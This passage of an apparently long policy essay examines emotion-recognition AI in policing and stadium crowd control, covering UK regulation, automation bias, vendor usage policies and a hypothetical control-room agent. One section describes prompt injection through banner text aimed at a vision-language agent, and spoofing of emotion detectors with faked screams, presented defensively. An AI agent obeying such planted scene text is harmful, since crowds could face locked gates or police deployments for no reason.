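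JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the framework to cover tools that infer information about "individuals or groups". The words "or groups" would remove the doubt under the EU's AI Act about crowd-scoring software that never labels individuals. Privacy International listed inferential technologies, and facial recognition at protests, under prohibited uses.

In its response of 4 November 2026, the Home Office promised a law covering police and other public bodies, with a new independent body to monitor compliance. It also said it wanted to support adoption of "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the rules would go into the Police Reform Bill, and the response says systems should rest on sound science. If the new body enforced that standard strictly, emotion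 recognition would find it harder to pass than facial recognition, whose results can be checked.

The accompanying announcement, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), does not mention emotion inference. It says the watchdog will oversee "current and future technologies" and could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police would be able to use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. That condition seems hard to apply to mood detection, which has no list of wanted people.

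In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked for more detail on how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and on who would decide whether each use of a technology works and is acceptable. For emotion recognition, the second question is by far the more important, because a high benchmark score is not evidence that the software predicts violence.

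*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for an AI Bill that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the proposed bans include "emotional inference", with the exact list to be settled after a public consultation. The government doesn't have to accept the proposal. Until Parliament passes new rules, a British police force that tried emotion inference software would have to justify it under the mix of common law, data protection, equality and human rights law that now governs facial recognition.

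## Whether AI agents should act on inferred emotions

In the cases described so far, a person decided whether an emotion score led to coercive action. An AI agent, which can act through software tools as well as answer questions, could replace that person. If a control room connected an agent to its radios, gates and cameras, the agent could send a unit, lock a turnstile or flag someone's face within seconds of receiving a score.

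The same agent could run at many sites at once. If it reads the crowd's mood at fifty stadiums once a minute for three hours, and only one reading in a thousand is a false alarm, it will make 9,000 readings and raise nine false alarms on average. If a person spends five minutes checking each alarm, probably nothing happens. If the agent acts immediately, a crowd will face a locked gate or a line of officers for no reason about nine times that afternoon. A bad software update could also cause the same mistake at all fifty stadiums in the same minute, which fifty human commanders would hardly ever do.

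An agent can also speed up the cycle in which acting on a forecast causes the predicted trouble. If it closes a gate because the anger score has risen, people back up behind the gate and start shouting, which raises the score again. The agent may then call the police before a steward has time to radio that the gate is the problem.

### Reporting, inferring, recommending and acting

An agent in a control room could have four roles, and a venue can allow some of them without the others.

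| Role | Example | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting what is visible | "People in block 12 are standing and shouting" | Yes, from the footage |
| Inferring emotion | "Block 12 is angry" | Only by asking the people there, and then imperfectly |
| Recommending action | "Send six stewards to block 12" | Partly, if the agent gives its reasons |
| Acting | Locking the gate behind block 12 | Often only after people have felt the effects |

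Products often merge these roles. The Chinese interrogation platform that rates a suspect's tension as "additional inspection suggested" turns a bodily signal directly into a recommendation. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) note that emotion classifications inform human decisions in some systems and directly trigger automated responses in others. Language models can also merge the first two roles by accident, since a description such as "an angry crowd is pressing against the barrier" combines an observation of the crowd's movement with a guess about its emotion.

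An agent can act without inferring any emotion, for example by opening another stairway when it detects that one is blocked. A ban on acting on inferred emotion would therefore still let agents do many crowd-safety tasks.

### When, if ever, an agent should act

The simplest rule is that an agent should never act on an inferred emotion. The best argument for it is that observable events and conditions are better triggers for the useful responses. A thrown bottle is a reason to send stewards, and a packed concourse is a reason to stop letting people in, whatever anyone feels. The rule is also easy to audit, because an inspector only has to check whether inferred emotions feed into any decision. Its drawback is that it would rule out a system that did give early warning, if someone built one. At present that drawback looks small, since no field trial has shown that inferring a crowd's mood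 prevented violence.

A second position would let agents act only to help, for example by opening exits when a crowd seems to panic. Mild responses like this are worth making even when the danger is fairly unlikely. But actions meant to help can also be dangerous. At Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield in 1989, police opened an exit gate to relieve a crush outside. Supporters came through it and down a tunnel into pens that were already full, and 97 people died. Lord Justice Taylor's official inquiry identified the failure to close off that tunnel as the immediate cause. An agent that detected fear outside the ground and opened the gate would have made the same mistake. It would have needed data on how full the pens were, which a fear score doesn't contain. Fear is also one of the emotions that current software recognises worst.

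Others would allow coercive actions if a person approves each one. The agent would watch hundreds of cameras, which no operator can do, and a trained officer who knows the law would make each decision and take responsibility for it. Most police forces would probably find this position natural. It depends on the officer being able and willing to refuse, which experiments can test.

The last position treats emotion as one signal among many. In principle, even weak evidence improves a forecast if the forecaster gives it the right weight. Suppose an agent uses noise, density and the history of a fixture to estimate a 10 per cent chance of violence, and an anger alarm is four times as likely before violence as when no violence follows. If the alarm is independent of the other signals, the chance rises to about 31 per cent. If the software raised the alarm because of the noise, which the agent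 has already counted, the chance should stay at 10 per cent, and an agent that raises it to 31 per cent has counted the noise twice.

Developers could test which of these is closer to the truth by removing the emotion score and checking whether the forecasts get worse. Until someone has done that at real events, an agent has no good basis for giving the score any weight.

### The argument that officers read moods anyway

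Police officers routinely judge people's moods and act on what they see, so it can seem odd to forbid a machine to do the same.

A constable who stops someone can be cross-examined about it, disciplined or sued. When an agent makes the decision, the vendor can blame the police's settings, the police can blame the vendor, and the operator can say that the system acted before anyone saw the alert. An agent can keep an exact log of what it received and did, which is an advantage over an officer's notes written from memory, but the log only helps if someone is accountable for the actions it records.

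A constable who is prejudiced or unwell misjudges people on one street, but an AI agent with a biased emotion score repeats the bias wherever it runs. The agent's bias may be easier to find and correct, though, because testers can show it the same footage many times.

Officers on the spot also usually know more about the situation than an agent does. They may have heard the joke that made people shout or seen who pushed first, and they can ask someone what is wrong. An agent may have views of the crowd from more angles than any officer, and could in principle collect reports from stewards, but one that receives only a score has none of this information.

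The comparison also assumes that officers are good at reading moods, but the audits of behaviour detection at American airports give little reason to think so. If officers often misread strangers, that is a reason to have them rely more on what people do rather than to automate mood reading.

### Whether people correct automated advice

Experiments on human review have produced mixed results. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained operators might do better, though they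 would also have many more hours to grow used to the aid.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

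The closest evidence from policing comes from Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police for a 2019 report. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of the 26 people flagged in the accepted alerts disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that the system had correctly identified eight of them and misidentified 14.

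The officers often overruled the software, but most of the stops were still mistakes. Their task was also easier than reviewing an anger alert would be, because they could compare a face with a photograph.

A venue could make review more useful by having operators describe the scene before they see the alert. It could also insert false alerts and record how many the operators approve. If they approve nearly all of them, human oversight isn't protecting anyone. Operators also need time to review each alert, and an agent that requests approval 40 times an hour leaves them too little time to do more than click.

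### When deception triggers an action

If an agent acts on inferred emotions, people can trigger its actions by fooling the emotion recognition. Someone could play recorded screaming to get a march's route closed. If supporters without tickets learn that an agent opens gates when it detects fear, they have a reason to act afraid.

Agents that use vision-language models have a further weakness, because these models read text in images. A banner could carry a sentence written for the agent, such as an instruction to report violence or to ignore one corner of the square. Developers can train a model to treat such text as part of the scene, but that training may fail on wording that nobody tested. It is safer to limit what the agent can do. For example, if the agent has no control over the gates, a banner can't make it lock one.

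### Who decides what an emotion means

Two papers from 2026 object to emotion inference for reasons beyond its error rate. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that people should have the final say over what their own emotions mean, a principle called affective sovereignty. Other writers had defended this principle on ethical grounds, but Inoshita tries to derive it from the limits of measurement.

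A "meaning distribution" is the share of all possible observers who would choose each label under fixed instructions. If two of five annotators label a message "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral", five votes are too few to tell whether observers in general are evenly split or mostly favour one label. A program may still label the message "confused" with high confidence. That confidence reflects how well the program predicts labels and doesn't show that the message had one clear meaning.

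Small groups of annotators also make emotions look clearer than they are. Suppose observers in general would split evenly between "angry" and "excited" over a clip of football fans. Three annotators, the usual number for the GAViD videos, would all agree a quarter of the time, and the clip would then enter the training data as a clear case. Two random observers would choose different labels for this clip 50 per cent of the time, but estimates based on three annotators would average only 33 per cent.

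Inoshita then adds the premise that nobody should treat a system's output as settling something the system can't determine. A kitchen scale marked in grams, for example, can't show which of two letters is heavier if they differ by a tenth of a gram. The final say goes to the person concerned, who knows the most about the context.

The definition is the weak point because the meaning distribution describes observers. Their disagreement about a fan's face may show only how ambiguous the face is, and the fan may know that he is excited. That supports giving him the final say because he has information the observers lack, but people could have argued this without the mathematics. Inoshita also accepts that emotion software can detect real differences between populations. A vendor could use that concession to defend a crowd score, even though a gate locked in response to the score would stop individuals.

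The practical proposal is to let people see, correct or reject what a system infers they feel, and for designers to keep inferring an emotion separate from intervening because of it. An app can ask its user whether an inference is right, but an agent that acts on 40,000 people within seconds can't ask them. The nearest substitute is for a steward to walk over and ask a few of them. This takes minutes, which is a reason for the agent to wait before acting.

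Ifländer and colleagues are more concerned with harm that accumulates. They argue that people whose expressions are consistently misread may start to limit what they show, or what they let themselves feel. The paper classifies possible harms without measuring how common they are, and much of its evidence concerns chatbots. But it describes a kind of harm that a review of single decisions would miss. If an agent sends extra stewards to the same block of supporters at every home match, each decision may look trivial, while the people in that block learn that the club regards them as a threat.

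### What AI companies forbid

Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its Azure Face service in June 2022. It closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. The company cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and demographic groups. Withdrawing a dedicated feature achieves less now, because a general vision-language model will label a crowd's mood if asked. Limits on emotion inference therefore depend mostly on what companies let customers do with general models.

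OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings", except for medical and safety reasons. This closely follows the EU's ban and leaves a similar gap, since it doesn't mention streets, stadiums or crowds. Other rules partly fill the gap. Customers may not classify individuals by their biometric data, a rule that would probably cover an agent that marks one supporter as aggressive because of his face. They also need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement uses.

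The rule most relevant to agents forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and these areas include law enforcement and migration. An agent that sent officers into a crowd on its own would break this rule whether or not it relied on inferred emotions. The policy doesn't specify how good the review must be, so an operator who approves every alert might satisfy it.

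Anthropic has prohibited the use of its models to build systems that "infer people's emotions for use cases like interrogation". The word "like" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers crowd monitoring. When Anthropic reworded its policy in 2025, it said it still restricted "surveillance, tracking, profiling, and biometric monitoring". In guidance on agents archived in December 2025, Anthropic tells customers not to use them to monitor people's behaviour or movements "without notification or consent". A stadium might argue that a notice printed on the back of its tickets counts as notification.

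### The Pentagon dispute

Such rules are easiest to enforce against small customers. A government can object to them, as the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) did in 2026, when it wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute didn't concern emotion recognition, but a nationwide system that monitored the mood of protests might well fall under the second restriction.

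On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a system.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions under different statutes. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that the department had worked with Anthropic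 for years despite its public advocacy, and acted only when the company refused a contract term. The dissenting judge concluded that the statute didn't authorise the designation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on military use of Anthropic's model as "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. A police force that ran a model on its own secure servers could break a contractual rule against emotion inference, and the vendor might never find out.

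A vendor can instead train the model to refuse. But Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the D.C. Circuit counted those restrictions among the reasons the department could regard it as a risk. A vendor may therefore lose the customer if it builds limits into the model, and limits set only by contract may go unenforced. Hegseth also told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, so a refusal by one company may only change which model the government uses.

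Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, makes the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on, because this creates uncertainty. His objection has some force for crowd safety too, since an agent should not start disputing its terms of service during a crush. It is also fair to ask why a company should decide what the police may do, when voters can't remove its executives. Both points support settling the limits in law before an event, but neither supports emotion inference itself.

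The appeals ruling is narrower than it may seem. It lets a department exclude a supplier under a federal procurement law, a power that a city police force doesn't have. It also doesn't oblige the company to permit the disputed uses, though Hegseth had warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to do that. The ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

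### An "anger rising" alert in a stadium

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent works in the control room of a stadium holding 40,000 people. It can view the cameras, read crowd density, message stewards and draft announcements. The emotion software sends it an alert that reads "anger rising, block 12, confidence 87 per cent".

The agent should first check for problems with the equipment, such as a camera that has moved or low sun reaching the stand. It should then look at what happened just before the alert. In this case the referee disallowed a home goal at 16:20, which would explain a good deal of shouting. The agent should also check whether the club has just done something that affects block 12, such as closing its nearest toilets. The physical signs matter most, so it should check whether people are moving towards the front, throwing objects or fighting, and whether the gangways are clear.

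The agent could report to the safety officer, who is in charge of the crowd, that most of block 12 has been standing and shouting since the referee disallowed a goal at 16:20. It could add that about fifteen people are blocking the lower gangway, but that density at the front hasn't changed and the cameras show no fighting or thrown objects. The agent can leave out the word "angry", because the safety officer can do everything necessary without it. It should still log the software's alert, because the club can't evaluate the software without later counting how many such alerts came before any trouble.

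The agent can ask the nearest steward to clear the gangway, since the blockage is visible and a mistaken request would do little harm. It can also ask that steward what people are upset about. It should decline to lock gates, call in police or hold people back on the basis of the alert. If a manager asks for pictures of the twenty angriest supporters, it should refuse and offer to look for people who have thrown something instead. It shouldn't pass the label to the police, because an officer on the concourse who is told "the system detected anger" may take it as an observation rather than an inference.

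Some decisions belong to people from the start. The safety officer decides whether to hold the crowd after the final whistle, and the police commander decides on arrests. The agent should give them the footage and its own description of it, and identify any areas it couldn't see, such as the back rows under the roof.

In a variation of this case, density at the front of the block climbs quickly at 16:24 and several people start climbing over the barrier. The agent should immediately alert the safety officer and the medical team and recommend whatever the stadium's emergency plan prescribes for a crush. If the plan lets it act alone, for instance by stopping the turnstiles that feed the block, it should do so on the basis of the density reading. The anger alert could do harm here. At Hillsborough, some officers at first thought people climbing the fences to escape were invading the pitch,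 and a screen labelled "anger rising" would encourage the same mistake.
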